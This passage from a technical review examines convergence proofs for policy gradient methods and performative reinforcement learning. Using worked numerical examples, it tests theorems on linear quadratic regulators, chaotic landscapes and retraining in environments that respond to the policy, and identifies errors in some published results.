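The cost in this example is a convex function of k, meaning that the line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With more state variables, this stops being true. For example, in a two-variable system whose next state is the action, one policy might set the first variable to −10 times the second and the second to zero, while another does the same with the variables swapped. Each policy brings the state to zero within two steps. Their average sets each variable to −5 times the other, so the state grows fivefold at every step. Two policies with finite cost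 can therefore have an average with infinite cost. Fazel and colleagues prove that with three or more state variables, the problem can also lack the usual weaker substitutes for convexity.

On a non-convex cost, gradient descent may stop at a point that is not the best. Fazel and colleagues exclude this with a property called gradient dominance:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ · ‖∇C(K)‖²,

where K* is the best policy and λ is a constant for the problem (unrelated to any penalty weight). Wherever the gradient is small, the cost is close to its minimum. In particular, no stabilising policy has a zero gradient except an optimal one. For the one-parameter controller λ is about 1.2, so a gradient of 0.1 guarantees a cost within 0.012 of the minimum. The true gap is nearer 0.0007, because the constant has to cover every stabilising k.

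Gradient dominance depends on the starting states being varied enough. The constant λ contains one over the square of the smallest eigenvalue of E[x₀x₀ᵀ]. That eigenvalue measures how much the starting state varies in its least varied direction. If the system always started from the same state, its trajectories might never include some directions, and the gradient could be zero even if the policy handled those directions badly. Random disturbances during the run can supply this variety.

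### Why the cost has to keep falling

Gradient dominance alone does not prove convergence. The usual proof also needs smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit change in K, a step of size η ≤ 1/L lowers the cost by at least (η/2)‖∇C‖². Gradient dominance makes this decrease at least a fraction η/(2λ) of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks geometrically.

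No single L works for the whole stabilising set, because the cost rises to infinity at its edge. Fazel and colleagues show, however, that the cost is nearly smooth away from the edge. If every step lowers the cost, the learner never visits a policy worse than its first one, so the starting cost C(K₀) limits how close it can get to the edge. A bound that holds for all policies with cost up to C(K₀) then holds for the whole run. Their step size for gradient descent therefore shrinks as the starting cost grows, and they specify it only up to a polynomial.

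The argument requires the law to stay fixed. If the coefficient rose from 1.2 to 1.26 between two updates, the multiplier under the policy k = 0.25 would rise from 0.95 to 1.01, making the system unstable even though the policy had not changed. When the environment responds to the policy, a proof has to bound how far the set of stabilising policies moves as well as how far the policy moves.

Fazel and colleagues also analyse two methods that rescale the gradient. The natural policy gradient divides the gradient by Σ, the sum of the products xₜxₜᵀ along the trajectory, and the Gauss–Newton method also divides it by a measure of curvature. Both converge faster than plain gradient descent, but the step sizes printed in the theorem are too large by a factor of two. Fazel and colleagues define the gradient as 2EΣ, where E is a matrix that is zero at the optimum, but their proof for Gauss–Newton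 uses a step based on E instead of 2E.

The one-parameter example shows the error. From k = 0.25, the printed natural-gradient step size is 1/(1 + 10.9), or 0.084. This step takes k to 1.948, where the cost is again 10.9, and the next step returns k to 0.25, so the learner alternates between these two policies forever even though the environment never changes. With half the step size, Gauss–Newton goes from 0.25 to 1.099, 0.829 and then 0.794, essentially reaching the optimum in three steps. The theorem's conclusion still holds after the correction.

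### Learning from trajectories

In most applications the learner does not know A or B and has to estimate the gradient. Fazel and colleagues analyse a method that adds a small random matrix to K, runs the perturbed policy for a fixed number of steps, and records the cost. Averaging the cost times the perturbation over many runs estimates the gradient. With enough runs of sufficient length, and a small enough perturbation, the method reaches a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The required number and length of runs grow polynomially with the starting cost and the other constants of the problem.

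Each perturbed controller must also stay in the stabilising set. At k = 0.25, a perturbation of −0.06 gives an unstable controller. Gaussian perturbations would leave the set with positive probability however small their variance, and the expected cost would be infinite. The method of Fazel and colleagues instead draws perturbations of a fixed size. They chose it over REINFORCE because the correlations in REINFORCE's estimates are harder to analyse. Their proof therefore does not cover REINFORCE, which practitioners are more likely to run.

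In *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Hambly, Xu and Yang (2020) extended the convergence result to systems with random disturbances and a finite time horizon. The cost is then a finite sum, so even an unstable policy has a finite cost and a gradient. They tested policy gradient on selling a holding of an asset and found it more robust than a model-based method when the model was wrong.

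### Finding a stabilising policy in the first place

All of the infinite-horizon guarantees above assume that the initial policy already stabilises the system. This rules out starting with no control when the system is unstable. In the one-parameter example, the cost at k = 0 is infinite.

Discounting lets gradient descent start from a policy that does not stabilise the system. It is equivalent to multiplying the state by an extra √γ at every step and leaving the costs undiscounted. The policy k = 0 then has a finite cost if 1.2√γ is below 1, which holds for any γ below 0.694. At γ = 0.5 its cost is 3.57, and gradient descent from there leads to k = 0.543, with a cost of 1.65. This new policy multiplies the state of the original system by 0.657 per step, so it stabilises that system.

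Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, turn this idea into an algorithm for a harder problem, in which the controller receives sensor readings that may reveal only part of the state. The algorithm starts from the zero policy with a small discount factor, improves the policy, raises the discount factor, and repeats until the factor reaches 1. They prove that a policy with discounted cost J remains stabilising if γ rises by any factor below

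1 + ℓ/(J − ℓ),

where ℓ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of Q and R. In the example ℓ = 1 and J = 1.65, so the factor is 2.54 and γ can go from 0.5 straight to 1. The algorithm has to estimate J from trajectories and doubles the estimate to be safe, so it proceeds in smaller increments.

When the learner has only partial readings, gradient dominance can fail and the stabilising set can split into separate pieces. A learner that takes small steps and keeps the cost finite cannot cross from one piece to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee a small gradient rather than the best policy. At each discount factor, their algorithm improves the policy only until the estimated gradient is small. While the estimate is above 2ε/3, every step lowers the cost by at least ηε²/9, and here too the falling cost keeps the policy stabilising. Because the cost cannot go below zero, the learner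 reaches a gradient of at most ε within 9J/(ηε²) steps, where J is now the cost at the start of the round.

The guarantee still requires the user to know how fast the uncontrolled system can grow and to have bounds on the size of the matrices for the actions and the sensors. A stabilising policy of the chosen form must also exist. The most demanding assumption is that policies with small gradients do not come arbitrarily close to instability. Otherwise, the increases in γ could become too small for it ever to reach 1. Zhang and colleagues verify this assumption for a narrow class of systems with a single input and a single unstable direction. The algorithm also stabilised their simulated cart-pole, which falls outside that class.

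### A flow that diverges while its cost converges

Step size cannot explain every failure in a fixed environment. *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Liu, Jing and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the parameters grow without bound even under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero.

Several controllers act on one linear system and share a single cost, unlike the players of a linear quadratic game, who each have their own. Each controller observes only part of the state, but some also observe what others do. In the example there are two controllers with the rules

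u₁ = −k₁x₁ and u₂ = −k₂x₂ + ℓu₁,

where ℓ is now an adjustable parameter. The second controller never observes x₁ directly. It can infer x₁ from u₁, and its action then depends on x₁ with weight −ℓk₁.

Liu and colleagues chose the system so that the first controller ideally does nothing and the second responds to x₁ with a weight of −0.288. But if the first controller does nothing, its action carries no information about x₁. The two can approach this ideal if k₁ shrinks towards zero while ℓ grows, keeping ℓk₁ near 0.288. The gradient flow does this, so the cost falls towards 0.2404, which no policy attains, and ℓ grows without bound.

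The regulator of Fazel and colleagues avoids this because its cost is coercive, meaning it goes to infinity whenever the parameters approach the edge of the stabilising set or grow without bound. The parameters therefore stay in a bounded region as long as the cost is falling. With the extra parameter ℓ, the cost is no longer coercive. Liu and colleagues make it coercive again by adding a penalty of (λ/2)ℓ², with λ = 0.001 in the example, and prove that the flow then always converges to a point where the gradient is zero. In the example, the best penalised policy has ℓ near 3.6 and a penalised cost of 0.2745. The lowest cost the controllers can reach without access to each other's actions is 0.3813.

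Stopping early also works to some extent. When Liu and colleagues stopped the unpenalised flow at a small gradient, the cost was 0.2416 and ℓ was 22.8. The second controller would multiply any error in its observation of u₁ by 22.8 in its own action. The cost does not include this effect because the model has no such errors.

The example required tuning one coefficient of the dynamics to place the best policy exactly in the gap, so it shows that divergence is possible, but not that it is common. In the paper's simulation with six controllers, the unpenalised flow reached the lowest cost that a single controller observing everything could achieve.

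### Checking stability from a finite sample

A learner that does not know the dynamics also needs a way to tell whether its current policy stabilises the system. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a test that uses finitely many trajectories and also covers nonlinear systems. They use a Lyapunov function L(s), which, like stored energy, is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and tends to fall over time if the system is stable.

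Their test takes M trajectories of T steps and averages L(s') − L(s) + αc(s), where c(s) is the squared distance from the target, capped at c̄, and α is a positive constant. If the average is at most −ε and T is at least b/ε raised to a power greater than 1, their theorem gives a probability of stability that approaches 1 as M grows. Here b = (β + α)c̄, and β is a constant such that L(s) never exceeds βc(s).

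No data can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem as stated cannot certify any policy. Along a trajectory, the differences L(s') − L(s) cancel except for the last value minus the first. The first value is at most βc̄ and the remaining terms in the sum are nonnegative, so the average is at least −βc̄/T. For the average to be −ε or less, T must therefore be at most βc̄/ε, which is less than b/ε. But the other condition requires T to be more than b/ε. With the published settings, the length condition requires more than 150,000 steps, while training used trajectories of 250.

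Han and colleagues also derive a learning algorithm, which does not depend on the theorem. It adds a term to REINFORCE for the value of L at the end of each trajectory, penalising policies that leave the system in a bad state when recording stops. On a simulated cart-pole, where the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, controllers trained with the new algorithm brought the cart and pole to rest from several starting positions. With plain REINFORCE, the pole kept swinging and the cart did not settle. This is one task with small networks, but it illustrates why a low cost over a short recording is weak evidence of stability.

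### Growth rates against discounting

Hernandez, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data*, model the state as drifting and diffusing in continuous time, with possibly nonlinear dynamics. They prove that a gradient flow with a bonus for randomness converges exponentially to the policy that maximizes the reward plus that bonus.

Real learners take finite steps and use estimated quantities. Hernandez and colleagues show that for these learners, the gap to the optimum shrinks geometrically only down to a floor, which depends on three errors. The first comes from the critic, the learned estimate of how good each state is. The second arises because a policy with finitely many parameters cannot always move in the desired direction. The third comes from the step size. If a learner has stalled above the optimum because of critic error, smaller steps may not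 help.

The proof requires the discount rate to exceed a weighted sum of two exponential rates that describe the dynamics under the policy. If the same system ran twice as fast, those rates would double, and the discount rate would have to rise with them. Similarly, the discounted cost of the one-parameter regulator is finite only if γ(1.2 − k)² is below 1.

If the state cannot leave a bounded region, the cost stays finite even when growth is faster than discounting. The faster growth instead affects the shape of the cost.

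### Chaotic dynamics

In a chaotic system, as described earlier, the return may fail to be differentiable if nearby trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks their effect. With λ now standing for the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the condition that Wang and colleagues give in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* is

λ > −log γ.

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.105, roughly ten times as high as at γ = 0.99.

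The proof considers two trajectories that start a small distance δ apart, so that they are roughly δe^(λt) apart after t steps. This separation reaches the size of the whole region after about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps, and the proof bounds the difference in discounted cost separately before and after T. Before T, the difference at step t is at most proportional to δe^(λt)γᵗ. Under the condition, this product grows with t, so the last steps before T dominate the sum, which is at most proportional to γᵀ. After T, the trajectories may be as far apart as the region allows, but discounting limits the total remaining difference to a multiple of γᵀ. Substituting for T turns γᵀ into δ raised to the power −log γ/λ, which is the bound given earlier.

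Their simplest chaotic example is the logistic map, s' = θs(1 − s), where θ is the policy's only parameter. They plot the return for θ between 3.3 and 3.9 and find that it becomes more jagged as γ rises. They say chaos begins at θ = 3.3, but it begins near 3.57. At 3.3, the state only alternates between about 0.48 and 0.82.

At θ = 4 the exponent is log 2, so small separations double on average at every step. Halving the initial separation delays the divergence by one step and multiplies the bound on the change in return by γ, which is a 1% reduction when γ = 0.99. To lower the bound tenfold, the separation would have to shrink by a factor of about 10⁶⁹, whereas a factor of ten is enough for a differentiable function.

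The bound is tight only when the cost continues to differ between the trajectories as they separate. To measure the roughness of a task, Wang and colleagues sample parameters around a chosen point with standard deviation σ and compute the variance of the return. If the return is smooth there, the variance shrinks in proportion to σ² or faster, so a plot of its logarithm against log σ has a slope of at least 2. A lower slope indicates roughness. The slope is twice the exponent, so the acrobot's exponent of 0.43 corresponds to a slope of about 0.86, compared with 1.98 for the inverted pendulum. Both figures are for γ = 0.9, a much heavier discount than most practitioners use.

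They also varied the discount factor on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Along the estimated policy gradient, the cost was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8, uneven at 0.9 and jagged at 0.99. The condition predicts this order. The robot's dynamics were the same in all three cases, so lowering γ alone can smooth the landscape. But at γ = 0.8 a reward ten steps ahead counts for only 11% of its value, so the policy that looks best may be a poor one for the original task.

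### What random policies repair

The hopper and acrobot plots show the drawback of deterministic policies. With Gaussian noise in the actions, the learner instead optimises an average of Q, which is smoother than Q itself. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that this average obeys the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads through a material. The average action corresponds to position and the variance of the noise to time. Adding noise therefore smooths out the finest detail in Q first, as heat flow does with temperature.

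According to the equation, if Q has ripples as a function of the action, noise with a standard deviation of half a wavelength reduces them to 0.7% of their height, while a standard deviation of a tenth of a wavelength leaves 82%. A chaotic system has ripples at ever smaller scales, and any fixed amount of noise removes all the sufficiently fine ones.

The same calculation applies to the narrow peaks that too much noise can erase. If the best action sits on a bell-shaped peak of width w, noise with a standard deviation of 3w lowers the peak to 32% of its height. With four independent actions, such as one for each rotor of a quadrotor, a peak equally narrow in every direction drops to 1% of its height.

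Training does not by itself keep the noise at the best level. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy with noise is never a strict local maximum of the averaged objective. Unless the average is completely flat, some nearby policy with less noise scores higher. A learner that can adjust its own noise therefore tends to reduce it, which brings back the detail that the noise had removed. This amounts to running the heat equation backwards in time, which can turn tiny errors into large ones. The analysis treats Q as known and fixed, but Q changes with the policy during training, so the result describes the tendency of a single update rather than a whole run.

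Randomness also gives no protection as the noise shrinks to zero. In *Fractal Landscapes*, Wang and colleagues add noise to their example of a state that grows until it hits a wall. Without noise, the state stays at the unstable equilibrium, and the slightest noise pushes it off. As the noise level increases from zero, the cost rises as steeply as the bound above allows, so its derivative with respect to the noise level doesn't exist at zero.

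Wang and colleagues also trained the hopper to stand, and the runs failed both with very little noise and with a lot of it.

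## Proofs that retraining reaches a stable policy

The convergence proofs for the linear regulator rely on the cost falling at every step. That argument fails when the environment responds to the policy, because a step that lowers the cost in the present environment can raise it in the next one. Proofs for performative settings therefore track the distance between policies instead of the cost. They show that retraining is a contraction, meaning that each round brings any two policies closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeated retraining then converges to the same policy from any starting point, and further retraining leaves that policy unchanged.

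### Performative prediction

The argument comes from supervised learning, where a model predicts outcomes instead of choosing actions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The simplest example is a biased coin, which can also represent lending. Borrowers belong to one of two groups, X = 1 or X = −1, and the model predicts that a borrower repays with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X, which depends on θ because a group with better scores gets cheaper loans. The most accurate model for the data that θ produces therefore has parameter 0.2 + 0.2θ. Repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and converges to 0.25.

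This model is performatively stable, since its predictions match the outcomes they bring about. It is not performatively optimal, because its average squared error is 0.1875, while the model with θ = 1/3 achieves 0.183. The model with θ = 1/3 exaggerates the difference between the groups, but the exaggeration makes repayment easier to predict.

The convergence theorem involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move per unit change in θ. L limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as θ or the data change. The curvature m says how sharply the loss bends upwards at the least (a loss of (m/2)θ² has curvature m). Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if

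ε < m/L.

If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε, so the gradients differ by at most εL. With curvature of at least m, this moves the best model by at most εL/m. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most εL/m, which is below 1.

Retraining can diverge beyond the threshold. If the loss is (m/2)θ² − Lzθ and the data point z equals εθ, each round of retraining multiplies θ by εL/m, so θ grows whenever ε exceeds m/L. Each step of gradient descent on the current data multiplies θ by 1 − η(m − εL), which is then also above 1 for every positive step size η. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that gradient descent can fail in this way whatever sequence of positive step sizes the learner uses.

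The sensitivity ε measures the size of a response but not its direction. If z were −εθ, each gradient descent step would multiply θ by 1 − η(m + εL), and small enough steps would converge at any sensitivity. Traffic likewise pushed the navigation app's policy back towards the stable point, whereas listeners' tastes pushed the music service's policy away from it. A theorem that uses only ε has to cover both cases, so its conditions can exclude systems in which learning would work.

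If the loss has no curvature, no positive sensitivity ε is small enough to guarantee that retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of the loss Lyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and y = εθ. From any start other than zero, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 for every positive ε. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's conditions fails. This matters for reinforcement learning because the return is linear in the occupancy measure and so has no curvature either.

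### A feasible set that moves

Mandal and colleagues extended the two solution concepts to policies. Let V(π; π') be the return of policy π in the environment that π' brings about. A performatively optimal policy maximises V(π; π), and a policy π_S is performatively stable if π = π_S maximises V(π; π_S).

The proof that a stable policy exists uses occupancy measures. Dividing an occupancy measure d(s,a) by its total for state s gives the policy. An average of two optimal occupancy measures is also optimal, which may not be true of two optimal policies, so a fixed-point theorem can be applied. The theorem guarantees that a stable occupancy measure exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but it does not guarantee that retraining will find it.

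To supply the missing curvature, they subtract a penalty. In each round the learner maximises

Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) − (λ/2)‖d‖²,

where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared entries of d. They omit the factor 1 − γ from the occupancy measure, so its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. The learner can choose only a nonnegative d that the present transition law P makes possible:

Σₐ d(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ d(s',a') P(s|s',a') for every state s.

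The left side counts discounted visits to s. The right side counts arrivals, either at the start or from another state.

If the policy changed only the rewards and not the transition dynamics, convergence would be easy to prove. Completing the square shows that the best d is the feasible one closest to r/λ. Projecting two points onto the same convex set never moves them further apart, so retraining is a contraction whenever λ exceeds the reward sensitivity ε_r. For ε_r = 0.001, setting λ = 0.002 would at least halve the distance to the stable point in every round.

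A change in the transition law moves the feasible set. In the clickbait example with θ = 0.5, the engaged user receives 3.45 discounted clickbait recommendations, which lead to 3.10 discounted visits to the bored state. If users react to this policy by staying bored for two sessions instead of one, the same 3.45 recommendations lead to 5.90 discounted bored visits, so no policy can still produce the old occupancy measure. In performative prediction, by contrast, every θ remains available however the data change.

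### Prices for states

Mandal and colleagues get around the moving set by working with the dual problem. It attaches a price h(s) to the visit-counting condition for each state. Without the penalty, these prices would be the values of the states. With it, the best occupancy measure is

d(s,a) = [ r(s,a) − h(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s') ] / λ

wherever d is positive. The dual problem is to find the right prices, and any list of S real numbers is a valid candidate whatever the transition law. Two environments can therefore have entirely different feasible sets while their prices still lie in the same space.

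The proof then follows a change around the loop. A small change in d alters the rewards and transitions by at most ε_r and ε_p times its size, where ε_p is the transition sensitivity. This alters the slope of the dual objective, whose curvature limits how far the best prices can move. The formula for d converts the change in prices back into a change in the occupancy measure. Theorem 1 concludes that retraining converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if

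λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

At twice this threshold, each round would at least halve the distance to the stable point. Eleven rounds would then bring the distance below 0.01 from any starting point.

With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.001, the threshold for λ is about 197,000. If there are four actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 247,000. At this threshold, the learner does little except spread its visits as evenly as it can, so the stable policy is almost unrelated to the task. Because the best d is the projection of r/λ, using the rewards can raise the return by at most 40/λ, or 0.0002, compared with ignoring them.

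### When a stronger penalty does not help

When the transition law responds strongly to the policy, retraining can fail to converge however large λ is, although Theorem 1 implies that a large enough λ ensures convergence at any sensitivity. Suppose that every action earns the same reward. All policies then have the same return, so retraining only minimises the penalty. The minimiser is the same for every positive λ, so if retraining fails to converge at one positive λ, it fails at all of them.

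A small case shows such a failure. A news app sends each new reader to a general feed with probability θ and to a local feed otherwise. Readers of the general feed stay there for good. Readers of the local feed settle permanently on sport with probability q and on politics with probability 1 − q. The app has two actions in every state, but after the first choice they make no difference. At γ = 0.9, the most even spread of visits has

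θ = (1 + 40.5c) / (42.5 + 40.5c), where c = q² + (1 − q)².

If all local readers settle on sport, θ = 0.5. If they split equally between sport and politics, the local feed can take more readers without concentrating visits, and θ = 0.339.

Now let q fall steadily from 1 to 1/2 as θ rises from 0.35 to 0.5, and stay constant outside that range. At θ = 0.5, local readers split equally, so retraining moves θ to 0.339. At 0.339 they all settle on sport, so retraining moves θ back to 0.5, and the two policies alternate forever. A stable policy exists near θ = 0.41, but each round multiplies a small deviation from it by about −1.4. The transition sensitivity is at most 3.4, and the theorem as printed would guarantee convergence for any λ above about 65 million.

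The mistake is in a lemma that bounds the magnitude of the Lagrange multipliers by 3S/(1 − γ)² for every λ. The multipliers actually grow with λ because they have to offset the penalty. In the case with 10 states and four actions, the bound is 3,000. But at λ = 197,000, the 40 bracketed terms in the formula for d have to add up to about two million, so at least one multiplier must have magnitude 26,000 or more. Another lemma treats transition matrices as symmetric, which they generally are not, so a repaired proof would also have different constants. Retraining may still converge when both sensitivities are 0.001, but the published proof does not establish it.

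### Gradient steps on occupancy measures

Theorem 2 of Mandal and colleagues concerns a learner that takes one gradient step per round:

d_new = projection of d + η(r − λd) onto the feasible set.

With S = 10 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires the transition sensitivity to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so a sensitivity of 0.001 is about 7,000 times too large. But the penalty can be much smaller. For a reward sensitivity of 0.001, λ must be at least 51.

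The theorem also fixes the step size at η = 1/λ. The old occupancy measure d then cancels, since d + (r − λd)/λ = r/λ, and the projection of r/λ is the exact solution of the penalised problem. Theorem 2 therefore describes the same update as Theorem 1 and gives no guarantee for smaller steps. It also limits ε_p, a condition missing from Theorem 1, and the news app shows that Theorem 1 needs it. The convergence rate in the main text omits a term of 1/2 that appears in the appendix. Without this term, the rate would imply that learning finishes in a single round whenever the transitions are fixed, even if the rewards still respond to the policy.

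Neither theorem covers policy gradient methods. The update is projected gradient ascent on occupancy measures, and the learner must know the new transition law to compute the projection. A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters θ from sampled trajectories, without this projection. Its objective is also generally not concave in θ, whereas the penalised return is concave in d. Mandal and colleagues warn that policy gradient methods "might not even converge to a stable point under changing environments".

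### Large state spaces

The thresholds above grow with the number of states, which rules out most applications. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) assumes that D known features describe each state-action pair, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The penalty applies to the discounted total of each feature instead of each entry of d.

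Their theorem sets a minimum for λ and a maximum for the transition sensitivity, and neither condition contains S. It includes problems with one feature for every state–action pair as a special case, where the penalty is the same as before. For 10 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.001, the theorem requires λ above 0.09 and a transition sensitivity below 0.0036. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is between about 0.1 and 5, so rewards can influence the policy. If the constants are right, this is a very large improvement on 197,000.

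According to the convergence rate formula, each round multiplies the error bound by 0.78 when the penalty λ is 0.1. Raising λ lowers this factor, but never below 0.375, because that part comes from how the transition law responds to the policy.

The guarantee is less useful for the large problems that motivated it. Its formula doesn't contain the number of states, S, but it relies on Mandal and Radanović's assumption that two different occupancy measures always have clearly different feature totals. A policy has A − 1 free probabilities in each state, where A is the number of actions. If the policies can reach every state, the number of features, D, must be at least S(A − 1) for the feature totals to distinguish them all. With a million states and four actions, that means at least three million features.

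### Environments that respond gradually

Users of a platform often take weeks to adapt to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of delay by making the next environment depend on both the deployed policy, with strength ι, and the previous environment, with strength ω. If ω is below 1 and the policy stays the same, the environment settles. The total response can then be up to 1/(1 − ω) times the initial response, or ten times at ω = 0.9.

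They compare three schemes. Repeated retraining updates the policy in every round. Delayed retraining keeps each policy in place for several rounds, so the environment has nearly settled before the learner optimises again. Mixed delayed retraining also waits, but trains on data from all of those rounds instead of only the last.

The theoretical minimum for λ contains an extra factor of ι under the delayed schemes, so waiting permits a weaker penalty when the policy has little immediate influence. Waiting also reduces the number of retrainings. With 10 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ω = 0.9 and exact knowledge of each environment, the bound on retrainings needed to come within 0.01 of the stable point is about 160 under the first scheme and 8 under the second. Each of the 8 involves several deployments, so the saving in calendar time is smaller. The delayed traffic example was similar, in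 that the learner could safely take larger steps if it measured after traffic had moved.

Mixing data helps when the environment changes slowly. The analysis weights the data with a factor v, which must exceed 1/ω. With ω = 0.9, v = 1.2 and five deployments of each policy, mixed retraining needs 28% as many samples per deployment as delayed retraining. When ω is small, v has to be large and mixing saves almost no samples, because data from earlier rounds describe an environment that no longer exists.

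Old data can also help when the environment responds immediately. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on earlier datasets as well as the latest one can converge at sensitivities where ordinary retraining may fail. This raises the convergence threshold by a third, by the paper's measure of sensitivity.

Rank and colleagues use results from Mandal and colleagues in their proofs, and their conditions also rely on λ to offset the transition law's response to the policy. Their comparison of the schemes is informative, but the thresholds for λ call for the same caution as Theorem 1.

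### Learning from limited or corrupted data

A learner that does not know the new environment must infer it from the trajectories of the policy it just deployed. If that policy never tries an action, the learner gets no data on the action's new consequences. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the optimal policy for the new environment visits no state–action pair more than B times as often as the deployed policy does. Under this assumption, they extend Theorem 1 to finite samples.

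Their bound requires far more samples than is practical. In the case with 10 states and four actions, with B = 2 and a target distance of 0.1, it exceeds 240 billion samples per round. The bound even rises as the environment becomes less sensitive, because they set λ in proportion to the sensitivity. A less sensitive environment therefore gets a weaker penalty, and sampling errors affect the solution more.

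*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers data in which a fraction of the samples may be arbitrary, for instance because they come from malicious users. Retraining is vulnerable to such samples because it weights each sample in proportion to d(s,a)/dₙ(s,a), the ratio between the occupancy the learner is considering and the deployed one. If the learner considers raising an action's occupancy from 0.01 to 1, one sample of that action has a weight of 1,000 in the gradient for the prices at γ = 0.9. A single false record among 1,000 can then shift an entry of the average gradient by 1.

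The proposed algorithm replaces the plain average with a robust estimate of the mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. It does this for the gradients of both d and the prices, and leaves the rest of the retraining loop unchanged. More data will not remove the error entirely, because the fraction of false records stays the same as the dataset grows.

The dependence on collected data can make learning performative even if the outside world never changes. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, study an agent that plans with a learned model and refits the model to the data its policy gathers, so the environment it plans in changes with its policy. They apply the sensitivity assumption of Mandal and colleagues to the refitting step and prove that the loop has a fixed point, but leave open whether repeated refitting reaches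 it. They expect convergence to be easier to prove if every policy visits all states and the model class can represent the true environment, because the policy would then affect only how often the agent observes each transition.

### How much return a stable policy can lose

Chen and Huang object that this line of work aims for stable policies rather than performatively optimal ones. In performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Kε/m of every optimal model, where K bounds how fast the loss changes with the data.

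A model can be close to the optimum in parameters and still perform badly. For the earlier loss with m = L = 1, z = 0.8θ and θ between −1 and 1, retraining shrinks θ by 20% per round and converges to zero. But the loss after the data have responded is 0.5θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst model in that range. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen when ε lies between m/(2L) and m/L, even though the convergence theorem applies there.

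For reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues bound the shortfall in return relative to the performatively optimal policy by a constant times the larger of

S^(5/3) A^(1/3) ε^(2/3) / (1 − γ)^(14/3) and εS / (1 − γ)⁴,

where ε is now the larger of the two sensitivities. The bound tends to zero with ε, so a nearly unresponsive environment has a nearly optimal stable policy. With 10 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, however, the first expression is about 34,000, while the return cannot exceed 10. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound would say something about this problem only for sensitivities below about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

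The bound also depends on a λ that balances two errors, because a stronger penalty distorts the objective more but keeps the stable policy closer to the optimal one. In this example the balance is at a λ of roughly 1,000, far below the 197,000 that Theorem 1 requires for convergence. With λ at 197,000, the corresponding guarantee would allow the stable policy's return to be up to 9.9 million below the best return in its own environment. The actual loss can be far smaller; it was about 5% in the one-state example.

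## Proofs about abrupt responses

The convergence proofs for retraining assume a bound on sensitivity, and no such bound exists if the environment jumps at a threshold. Suppose a policy plays action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action b always gives a reward of 0.5, while action a gives 0.7 if θ is below 1/2 and 0.3 if θ is 1/2 or more. Viewers might behave like this if they enjoyed a genre until it filled half of their feed.

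The best policy for the present rewards always plays a when θ is below 1/2 and never plays it otherwise. No policy is optimal in the environment it brings about, so none is performatively stable. Repeated retraining alternates between θ = 0 and θ = 1. A learner that follows the fixed-environment gradient with step size 0.5 adds 0.1 to θ when θ is below 1/2 and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. Starting from 0.35, it moves to 0.45 and then alternates between 0.55 and 0.45 forever. Step sizes that shrink to zero would make θ converge to 1/2, but b earns 0.2 more than a there, so that policy is not stable either.

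Thresholds are common when people act on predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

Even when the response is continuous, finding a stable point may be infeasible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when the ratio εL/m from the retraining theorem is allowed to be slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No efficient algorithm is known for that problem.

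### Learners that estimate action values

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies an earlier case of non-convergence, with value-based learners in performative environments. These learners estimate the value of each action and usually play the one with the highest estimate.

They proved that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it eventually plays only the actions it estimates to be best. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal given that policy, which amounts to performative stability in the states the learner keeps visiting. Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy, but one that responds discontinuously may have none.

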